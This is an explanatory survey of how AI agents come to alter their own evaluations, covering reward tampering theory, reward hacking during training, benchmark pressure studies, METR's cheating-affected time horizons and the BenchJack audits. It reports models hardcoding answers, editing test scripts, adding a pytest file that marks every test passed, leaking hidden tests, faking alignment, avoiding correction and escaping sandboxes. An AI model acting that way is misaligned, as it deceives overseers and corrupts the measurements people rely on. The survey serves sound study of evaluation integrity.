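A classifier can also come to change its inputs because this raises its score, even if no one designed it to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines such a shift as any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The paper's main example is a news recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its audience into people whose clicks are easier to predict.

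Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would raise the score. The incentive is "revealed" if a learner with unlimited training and capacity would learn the behaviour, and "hidden" if it would not. For instance, a recommender that learns only from the current click cannot learn that today's article makes tomorrow's reader more predictable.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Developers who train the learner only on its immediate reward would expect it never to cooperate, and a simple learner almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations,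 the learners often cooperated. A learner that cooperated in the previous round has more points now, so the method tends to copy it, although no single learner takes future rewards into account.

The same thing happened in a simulated news service. The recommender was a one-layer network that chose an article type for each user. Under population-based training, its accuracy rose faster, and the mix of users and their interests shifted faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually had only one type of user. The result shows that changing the training method can increase the shift without any change to how the score is defined. It doesn't show how large the effect is in real services, because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that articles influence readers.

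The proposed remedy rotates the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner changes its environment, another benefits. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news service.

Population-based training resembles the selection step in a self-improving system, since both copy whatever scored well. Neither needs a model that intends to change its own test. Krueger and colleagues add that human feedback creates a similar opportunity, because a system can satisfy people by changing what they prefer.

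### Feedback through deployment and actions during a test

These results rule out one simple version of the distinction, that agents change their later inputs and classifiers don't. The table compares the cases by how the change gets to later inputs and whether it can also reach the scorer.

| Situation | When later inputs change | What carries the change | Can it reach the scorer? |
|---|---|---|---|
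| Image classifier on a fixed test | Never | Nothing | No |
| Loan classifier that a bank retrains | Between one version and the next | Customers who react to the bank's decisions | No |
| News recommender scored on live clicks | During the measurement | Readers | No |
| Agent in an unlocked workspace | At any step | The agent's own commands | Yes |

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeated cycle in which developers optimise a model and the data then shift when they deploy it. Between those two steps, the bank can test its loan classifier on saved records and get a correct score for those records. The customers' later reactions create a validity error, because the records no longer describe the people the bank will serve. An agent, however, can change its inputs before anyone has read a score.

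The loan classifier also can influence its data only by giving different predictions. The bank decides what to do with them, and the customers decide how to react. An agent can choose a particular file, change it, check the result and try again if the change didn't work. This makes it much easier to make a precise change, such as deleting exactly the images its network gets wrong.

Perdomo and colleagues strengthen the objection by pointing out that reinforcement learning is a case of performative prediction. The agent's behaviour takes the place of θ, and the data are the states it visits and the actions it takes. Their framework therefore covers an agent that changes its later inputs, and in this respect the agent differs from the loan classifier only in degree.

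The framework assumes that the loss function ℓ stays the same whatever the model does. A bank's predictions can change which customers default, but not how the bank counts its errors. An agent that edits the evaluation script changes ℓ, so the framework's results on stable points no longer apply. The framework also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data. If an agent leaves files or notes behind, its second run starts from a different workspace, which breaks this assumption unless the description of the agent's environment includes those files and notes.

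The news recommender is the closest a classifier comes to an agent, because developers measure it on readers it is already influencing. A recommender that drives away unpredictable readers creates a validity error if developers define the test as the clicks of whoever uses the service. If they instead choose a fixed group of readers in advance, driving some of them away is an integrity error, because it removes inputs that the testers had supplied. A classifier is therefore static only in a test where its outputs cannot affect its later inputs, such as one on saved clicks.

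## Why an agent alters its measurement when it can

Write access makes tampering possible, but many agents that have it don't tamper. In Thaman's benchmark, all 13 models could reach the same scoring scripts, yet their exploit rates differed widely, even between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture. Tampering therefore also depends on disposition, meaning how likely an agent is to tamper when it can. If 10% of workspaces leave the scorer writable and an agent edits a writable scorer 5% of the time, it edits the scorer in 0.5% of its runs. Better permissions reduce the share of workspaces with a writable scorer, and training can raise or lower how often the agent edits one.

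For a static classifier the first number is zero, so no kind of training can lead it to tamper.

### Two ways to earn more reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when an agent gains by tampering. At each time t, the world is in a state S_t and a reward function Θ_t is in force, so the agent receives the reward R(S_t; Θ_t). A standard agent chooses its actions to maximise the sum

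Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t)

An action can increase this sum by changing the state, as when the agent in the CIFAR-10 workspace improves the network. It can also do so by changing Θ_t, as when the agent edits the evaluation script so that the same network gets a higher score. Both gains count equally in the sum, although people benefit only from the better network.

In their main example, an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

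R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each Θ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the values should be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start out reversed by mistake. If the agent passes the tile where the user stands, the user corrects both values. Two other tiles each flip one of the values when the agent steps on them.

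Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks. The agent earns 1 per step if it passes the user and brings in the diamond, or 2 if it avoids the user and brings in the rocks. A standard agent does best by flipping the diamond value to +1 and bringing in all three objects, which earns 3 per step but is worth −1 by the user's standard.

Everitt and colleagues also count avoiding the user as tampering, because the user expects the reward function to become correct only if the agent doesn't avoid the correction. An agent can therefore tamper without editing anything.

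### Judging plans by the present reward function

One remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by the reward function in force at the moment of planning. At time k, the agent then maximises

Σ_{t>k} R(S_t; Θ_k)

Because Θ now has the subscript k, the agent scores later steps with its present reward function, so a later change to that function can't raise the sum directly. At the start of the grid example, the present function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds, so bringing in both rocks is worth 2 per step. Changing the function to reward diamonds and then bringing in all three objects is worth only 1, because the present function still subtracts a point for the diamond.

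This removes the reason to flip the tiles, but the agent may still avoid the user. If the user corrects the values, the agent's later steps will follow the new function and push the rocks out again, which is bad according to the present function. An agent that foresees this will avoid the user and collect rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a second version, which plans as if the present function will govern all its later steps, even though it won't. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes the user's tile, receives the correction and collects the diamond.

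| Agent | What it does in the grid | Reward received per step | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flips the diamond value and brings in everything | 3 | −1 |
| Present function, foresees later changes | Avoids the user and brings in the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Present function, ignores later changes | Accepts the correction and brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Learns what the user wants | Goes to the user first, then brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |

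The second agent never alters its reward function, but it does the most harm by the user's standard. Its resistance to change would be useful if the function were right and an accident might damage it. The better version depends on whether people need to protect the function or correct it.

The agent in the last row treats the user's wishes as a hidden fact and the user's corrections as evidence about that fact. It gains by making the evidence more informative, so it seeks the user out. Another version imagines that it had followed a harmless fixed policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It predicts what the reward function would have become under that policy, and then maximises that function.

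### What the remedies assume

An agent that evaluates outcomes with its current reward function and ignores later changes to that function has no incentive to tamper with it if two assumptions hold. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, for example, another program reads the scoring file and allocates computing time based on its contents, because editing the file then benefits the agent. Second, the reward must depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force later. If the agent instead foresees later changes, a third assumption must also hold, that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

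To learn the user's wishes, an agent needs a model of how those wishes lead to corrections. The designer has to supply this model because the agent never observes the wishes directly. If the model is wrong, the agent may treat a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent may also seek more information than people would like to give, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

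None of this prevents an agent from feeding false inputs to an intact reward function. In a second grid, the agent sees only a few tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in view. The agent can attach fake diamonds to its field of vision, like pictures taped to a camera lens. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's belief about where the diamonds are. A fake picture doesn't change that belief, since the agent needs accurate beliefs to predict what it will see later. But the reward function has to read the beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are the internal activations of a large network.

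Everitt and colleagues note that their causal diagrams can show that an agent has no incentive to change something, but can't show that it has one. Their proofs also don't address the validity error. An agent with a badly chosen reward function will pursue the wrong goal even if it has no incentive to change that function.

### Decoupled approval

Many methods for teaching an agent the right reward function use feedback on hypothetical actions, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. One is decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020. A supervisor approves or disapproves of actions according to how good their consequences are likely to be. In ordinary training, the supervisor judges the action the agent has just taken, so an action that corrupts the feedback also receives the corrupted feedback. With decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and asks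 for feedback on another, drawn independently from the same probability distribution.

An invented example shows why it helps to request approval for an action drawn independently of the one the agent takes. Suppose an honest action deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever approval the system records at that step. In ordinary training, tampering gets 10 and the honest action gets 1, so training favours tampering. If the approval is instead for an independently drawn action, and the agent tampers with probability p, the average recorded approval is 1 + 10p for the honest action and 10p for tampering. The honest action stays ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers.

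This works because the corruption raises both approvals equally. If the agent could make the system add 10 only when the question is about tampering, the averages would be 1 and 10p, and training would favour tampering whenever p exceeded 0.1. The supervisor must also be able to recognise a bad action from its description, because a test edit that looks like a routine repair could win approval without any corruption.

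### How training finds an exploit

The agents in these models plan ahead and keep learning while people use them. Developers usually train a language model first and then run it with fixed weights, and the model may never plan to maximise anything. Training still increases the reward it earns, by making rewarded behaviour more frequent.

In a simple model of this process, each training step multiplies the odds of tampering by e^(ηg), where g is the average extra reward that tampering earns over honest work and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000, η is 0.1, and tampering always earns the full reward of 1. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, g is 0.8 and the odds are even after about 86 steps. If honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, g is 0.05 and reaching even odds takes about 1,380 steps. Honest work also improves during training, which slows the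 growth further. Agents should therefore learn to tamper much faster on hard and impossible tasks than on easy ones.

If the agent never tampers to begin with, its odds of tampering stay at zero. This may be why researchers have sometimes failed to produce reward hacking on purpose. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a first attempt with Qwen3 models, mainly the 8B and 14B versions, in which reinforcement learning alone didn't elicit it. The smaller Qwen3 model that learned to replace run_tests() occasionally tried the exploit even before training, which gave training something to reinforce.

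Opportunities to score well without doing the task are common in real training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during a single training run. Some environments were broken, but others gave answers away. One returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another kept the real repair in the project's version history. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, during a month-long freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults including reward hacking and broken tasks.

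*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether training encourages cheating or only fails to correct cheating that was already there. It takes models that answer questions about images, compares each one before and after reinforcement learning, and checks the answers independently. In some settings, the answers whose reward had risen during training were wrong more often than the answers overall, so training was selecting answers that the independent check rejected. The scorer rewarded these wrong answers without having been altered, so the errors are validity errors, but the same selection would favor an edit to the scorer that raised the reward.

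Training a model to have good character doesn't reliably prevent later reward hacking. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow rules or values, then trained them further in coding environments that they could exploit. The character training did not prevent reward hacking on impossible coding tasks.

### What a model learns before it cheats

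In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for changes inside a model before it began to cheat often. They trained seven open models on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests to determine the reward. A program could cheat these tests by returning an object that equals everything, by ending the test program early, or by adding a configuration file that changes the results. The researchers used a complete set of tests, separate from the reward, to check whether the program worked.

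In the main run, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share of cheating answers approached 65%. The model first became better at programming, but further training on the same reward replaced much of that skill with exploits.

Beigi and colleagues tracked three abilities during training: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the incomplete tests will accept it, and finding a way to exploit the difference. They measured each by reading the model's reasoning, asking it about fixed programs, and looking for matching patterns in its internal activations. The abilities appeared in that order, all before cheating became frequent. Versions of the model that scored high on the questions about fixed programs but still cheated little tended to cheat much more later in training.

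Their sample of reasoning about one sorting problem shows a gradual change. At step 20, the model sorts the list. At step 40, it returns an object that equals everything and calls this a correct solution. By step 80, it expresses doubt. At step 140, it writes that the object doesn't solve the problem but will pass the tests, and submits it anyway. Judging by the written reasoning, the exploit began as a mistake and became a deliberate choice.

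The order of events doesn't prove that these abilities cause the cheating. A model that is improving at programming would probably get better at judging programs anyway, and a direct question about what the tests miss may prompt reasoning that the model wouldn't have produced otherwise. Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which Beigi and colleagues removed the three patterns from the model's activations. The model then cheated less, while its programming ability remained largely intact.

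When the researchers switched to a reward based on the complete tests, visible cheating fell, but the model could still describe how to exploit the incomplete tests. It quickly returned to cheating when they restored the old reward. A low rate of tampering under a sound scorer is therefore weak evidence about what the same model would do under a faulty one.

### From loopholes to wider misbehaviour

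MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied whether exploits learned in realistic training lead to other misconduct. They gave a pretrained model documents containing hints about how to hack, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet had not used these hacks during its own training, so the environments alone had not been enough to teach them.

With the hints, the model learned to hack. Other bad behaviour appeared at the same point in training, according to the researchers' summary, quoted in the newsletter thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The model considered malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors, pretended to be aligned and sabotaged research. When the researchers presented hacking as acceptable during training, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Strict prompts against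 hacking had the opposite effect, as The Decoder reports in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. This is probably because the model is rewarded for disobeying when the prompt forbids hacking but training still rewards it.

Permission to reward hack seems to matter more in the prompt than as background knowledge. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. The documents didn't prevent the wider misalignment.

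In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test on a much more capable model. It had deliberately trained this Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier training runs or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. It then gave the model simulated cybersecurity tasks in which another language model invented the result of every tool call. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in these simulations.

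Because the model was compared with itself before training, this is good evidence that training on exploitable tasks can create the disposition. The size of the effect is harder to judge because Anthropic deliberately chose faulty environments, with far more loopholes than a production model would encounter, and its summary gives no rates. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its quality control matters, though it states that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment.

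The effect was narrower than in the 2025 study. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the new model did no worse than an ordinary Opus on alignment tests that involved no hacking or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But Anthropic could get it to help by adding a prompt about grading and making a grader clearly visible. The two studies used different models and environments, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

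### Pressure from a user

An agent's tendency to alter its measurement also depends on what happens during a task. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents on 34 machine-learning tasks in a benchmark called AgentPressureBench. The workspace contained the labels for a public test set, but the agents could not access the labels for a private one. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

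Chen and colleagues counted a run as exploitative if the agent used the public labels as a shortcut. This is leakage, but it is still relevant to the agents' motive, since they had to choose between improving their method and raising the number the user was asking about.

Agents took the shortcut in 403 of 1,326 runs, or 30% (the paper's conclusion gives 462). Agents that did better on the private tests took it more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. GPT models mostly copied the labels into their answers, and Claude models mostly trained on them. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning but rarely did either, so that kind of training doesn't always produce this behaviour.

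The researchers then varied the tone of the user's messages for four of the strongest agents on three tasks, and ran each combination once.

| User pressure | Typical message | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "Please try another clean improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Medium | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
| High | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
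| Very high | Swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

The exploits came earlier under more pressure, up to a point. If pressure had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 9 runs would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But the messages differ in more than pressure. The low-pressure user asks for a "clean" improvement, which an agent could take as a request not to use the labels.

Instructions had a larger effect. Under the default prompt, with high pressure, the agents took the shortcut in all 12 runs. When the prompt asked them to treat the labels as part of a held-out test set, they took the shortcut in nine. An explicit ban on using the labels for training, tuning or prediction reduced this to one run in 12, though with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 38%.

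### Three explanations

An agent may alter its measurement because it has learned to pursue the score, because it has misread what people want, or because it is imitating bad engineering practice. Any of these causes can lead to the same edit to a test, but how the agent would react to a change in the situation depends on the cause.

OpenAI calls the first of them reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model has some representation of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward, either as an end in itself or to protect another goal. OpenAI compares this with an X-ray classifier that recognises the hospital instead of the disease. But the classifier can only use what is in the image, while an agent can use information about its grader.

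If a model is reward-seeking, its behaviour should change when the grader does. Anthropic's deliberately trained model fits this prediction well, since it gave dangerous help when a grader was visible and refused otherwise. The models Beigi and colleagues studied also fit, since they switched to other exploits when the researchers blocked the ones in use. This second result is not decisive, because continued training would reinforce whichever exploit still worked, even in a model with no representation of a grader.

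If an agent alters its measurement because it misread the instructions, clearer instructions should stop it. That is mostly what happened in AgentPressureBench, where the default prompt asked for a higher public score and didn't forbid using the labels. Two agents interpreted the wording closely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed copying the labels, then reread the explicit ban and dropped the idea. Claude Opus 4.6, under the softer reminder about held-out data, decided not to train on the labels but then copied them into its submission. Misreading can't explain every case, though. OpenAI's o3 still passed a third of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks in *ImpossibleBench* under the strictest prompt, and the model that Beigi and colleagues trained eventually wrote that its exploit didn't solve the problem.

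If a model hacks by imitation, its hacking should depend on what it has read or seen, even when no reward is involved. Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary evidence of this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to hack without demonstrating it, and hacking rose or fell as a result. Vaid's agents also copied accepted cheats without further training. Programmers sometimes disable failing tests and leave hard-coded values in their code, and a model trained on their work could pick up the habit. Imitation can supply the first few exploits that a faulty reward then reinforces, but it can't explain why exploits go from rare to dominant during training on that reward.

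A habit can also spread to situations where it isn't rewarded. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that never mentioned one. The model had learned to do this in environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer, and Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove the habit. The notes began as a way to please a grader, but on the other tasks an observer couldn't tell whether the model wrote them in case there was a hidden reviewer or out of habit.

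The causes can also combine within a single case. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions incorrectly stated that they had no internet access, so a misunderstanding played some part. In its August account, Anthropic also pointed to biased reasoning that may have let the models keep believing the systems were simulated, and to a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause and found that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

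## What a test score can still show

When a tester reports that a static classifier is 90% accurate, give or take 1.4 points, readers mainly need to know where the test images came from. A tester who reports 90% for an agent also has to show that the agent did not alter the measurement. If the agent broke the rules in some runs, the tester has to decide how to count those runs, and this decision can change the score more than a real improvement in the agent would.

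In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate how long a task it could complete. From one set of runs, METR got about 11 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 11 hours. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The curve has the form

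p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 2-hour tasks, half of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The estimates for the strongest models were already uncertain for reasons unrelated to cheating. To find h, METR needs tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its estimate of 12 hours has an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. The estimates also depend on how the data are analysed. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons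 of recent models by up to 20%.

### Three results from one set of runs

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff also look for them by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles their scores. (These checks are part of METR's current procedure. Thaman's claim that cheating on METR's tasks goes undetected refers to the original 2025 study.) GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested on the same harness.

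| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours both lie outside the first interval, because an interval like this covers only chance variation under one rule, not the effect of choosing a different rule.

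An invented example shows how each rule goes wrong. An agent makes 100 runs on tasks that take a person 16 hours. If it never cheated, it would succeed in 50 of them. But it cheats in 40 runs, and without cheating it would have failed in 30 of those and succeeded in 10. The other 60 runs contain 40 successes and 20 failures. The last column gives the time horizon that each success rate implies if β is 1.

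| Rule for cheating runs | Success rate | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 11 hours |
| Discard | 67% | 32 hours |
| Count as successes | 80% | 64 hours |
| (Honest work throughout) | 50% | 16 hours |

Counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure because the agent could have done 10 of the tasks it cheated on honestly. If it cheated only when it couldn't do the task, this rule would give exactly 50%. Counting cheating as success credits the agent with 30 tasks that it couldn't do. Discarding the runs leaves too high a share of successes because this agent cheats mostly when it would otherwise fail. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding also left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

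If the testers find all the cheating, the honest success rate lies between the rate that counts cheating as failure and the rate that counts it as success. In the example, counting cheating as success doubles the success rate, from 40% to 80%, and multiplies the time horizon by six. The horizon grows more because, when β is 1, it is proportional to the ratio of successes to failures, which rises from 40:60 to 80:20.

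The choice between counting copied answers as failures and discarding them matters less for a plain pass rate. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the known fixes in the version history. Counting those answers as failures would lower the score to about 61%, and discarding them would lower it to about 77%.

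Whether overestimates or underestimates do more harm depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to hire out the agent as a programmer should worry more about overestimates, so counting cheating as failure is the safer rule. Someone assessing whether a model is dangerous should worry more about underestimates, which that rule can produce because it ignores the skill needed to break into a test environment.

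### Leakage in METR's examples

In one example from METR, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Both are leakage because the model read hidden material but didn't change the scorer, so the inflated score is a validity error.

METR's definition of cheating also covers tampering, so other runs may have included it. But these examples show that an agent can make a score nearly useless without changing the measurement.

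METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable use of indirect evidence, but the benchmark scores also need evidence of integrity.

METR's larger update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that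 take a person about a working week.

Longer tasks ease the shortage of tasks that strong models fail, but testers still have to decide how to count cheating. Some of the open-ended tasks have no automatic scorer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. An agent can overwrite a scoring script but not a human judge, although it may still mislead the judge.

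Even a score that nobody has altered may not predict how useful an agent is at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. METR itself found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. These gaps are validity errors, so proving that nobody altered the scorer wouldn't reduce them.

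### Held-out tests, edited files and model judges

None of the three rules can correct for cheating that the testers miss. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three ways of detecting cheating. Coding agents had ten minutes for each of 154 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The workspace held the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that ran them, and the agent could edit all four.

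The main comparison used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents clearly hacked in 5 of 435 runs (1.1%). Claude hardcoded answers in three runs, Codex did so in one, and Gemini edited the test script in one. The other nine problems had tests that contained errors or rejected some correct answers, and the agents hacked in 9 of 27 runs (33%) on those problems.

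These counts leave out what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, programs that handle many inputs but don't solve the general problem. Claude submitted them for 20.7% of the problems with sound tests. Including them would raise Claude's hacking rate on those problems from about 2% to about 23%, so readers need to know how a study defines hacking to interpret the rate it reports.

| Method | What it flags | Results |
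|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Programs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones | Sound problems: found 2 of 5 hacks; 4 of 9 alarms were honest programs |
| Edited-file detection | Any change to the test files, including deletion | Found one edit and at least five deletions, none of which affected a result |
| GPT-5 as a judge | Final programs that look like hacks | Codex and Claude, all problems: missed 2 of 12 hacks; wrongly flagged 3 of 296 other programs |

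Held-out tests did poorly because they detect a program that doesn't generalise, whatever the cause. The four honest programs they flagged were too slow or missed an unusual case. They did not flag two of Claude's hacks, because those failed even the visible tests, or Gemini's, because its program was correct. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions also passed every test, including the hidden ones.

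The results on edited files show that an alteration doesn't always make the score false. Gemini often deleted the test script after its program had passed, probably because it had been trained to clean up its own test files. It edited the script only once, to remove a time limit, and the program also passed the original script. The integrity error was therefore zero each time. All the other hacks on sound problems were hardcoding, which can't trigger this alarm.

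The judge did best, but it saw only the problem and the final program, so it couldn't notice an edit to another file or one the agent had undone. Its figures may also be too favourable. People reviewed only 27 cases, mostly ones that some method had flagged, so a hack that no method flagged counted as honest work. Gabor and colleagues also expect judges to do worse on large software projects, where other researchers have had less success with them.

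*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known exploits in a suite of modified text games, so that a fixed check can establish whether an agent used them. This removes the judge's errors in detecting the planted exploits, but agents may also find others.

### How many alarms are right

A detector's error rates don't tell a tester how many of its alarms are right, because this also depends on how common tampering is. If π is the share of edits that are tampering, r the share of tampering that the detector finds (its recall) and f the share of harmless edits that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are right is

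πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In the audit of self-improving agents described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless counterparts. Suppose it checks 1,000 edits, of which 50 (5%) are tampering. At those rates, it would find about 43 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 88 of the 950 harmless edits. Only 43 of its 131 alarms (33%) would be correct.

If half the edits were tampering, as among the planted pairs in that test, 90% of the alarms would be right. That share would fall to 33% if 5% of edits were tampering, and to 9% if 1% were. In the 5% case, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 9.3% to about 0.5% for 90% of the alarms to be right. The 33% figure may be too pessimistic for real projects, since the harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering.

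The same calculation applies to whole runs. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR's automatic judge missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the other runs. At these rates, it would have flagged about 15 runs correctly and 35 wrongly, so about 30% of its flags would have been correct. In EvilGenie, the GPT-5 judge missed the same share of hacks, but 10 of its 13 flags were correct, mostly because it wrongly flagged only 1% of the other programs.

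A detector that is usually wrong when it raises an alarm can still save work. In the example with 1,000 edits, reviewers need to read only 131, though they would miss about 7 cases of tampering among the other 869. But if the testers treated every alarm as a violation, they would penalise twice as many harmless edits as cases of tampering. This is a good reason for METR to have people check the flagged runs before it settles its scores.

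Testers can also estimate how common tampering is without reviewing every alarm. If a is the share of edits that the detector flags, then

π = (a − f) / (r − f)

In the example, a is 13.2% and the formula returns the correct 5%. The answer is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, f, though. The same number of alarms would mean that 1.6% of the edits were tampering if the true rate were 12%, and 8.9% if it were 6%. A count of alarms is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers measured the detector's errors on similar work.

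### Auditing a benchmark before anyone uses it

Testers can also look for weaknesses before any agent takes the test. Wang, Li and colleagues, most of them at UC Berkeley, built an auditing system called BenchJack for this purpose. It directs a coding agent, Claude Code in the main experiments, through three stages:

1. It reads the benchmark's code and maps where the scorer handles anything that a tested agent can influence.
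2. It searches for eight types of flaw, such as answers stored within the agent's reach, a scorer that runs the agent's code, or an agent and scorer that share an environment.
3. It writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official procedure and revises it to get the highest score it can without doing the tasks.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks and got a working exploit for each. An exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during the test. The exploits worked on nearly all the tasks in nine of the benchmarks and on less than 90% of those in the tenth, AgentBench. BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws, many affecting only one task.

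The exploit for SWE-bench Verified takes nine lines. Before scoring, the benchmark restores its own test files but keeps any new files the agent has added, so the agent can add a pytest configuration file that relabels every test as passed. In eight of the ten benchmarks, including this one, the main flaw left the scorer or the results it relied on open to tampering. In the other two, WebArena and MLE-Bench, the main flaw was leakage, because the agent could reach the answers.

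These near-perfect scores show how weak the benchmarks are, not how models ordinarily behave. BenchJack had instructions to cheat, the benchmark's source code, a list of flaws to look for and the chance to revise its exploit until it worked. In an ordinary test, a model is told to do the task and may never look at the scorer. Even if every task in a benchmark can be exploited, a model that cheats in 1% of its runs can gain at most one percentage point from cheating.

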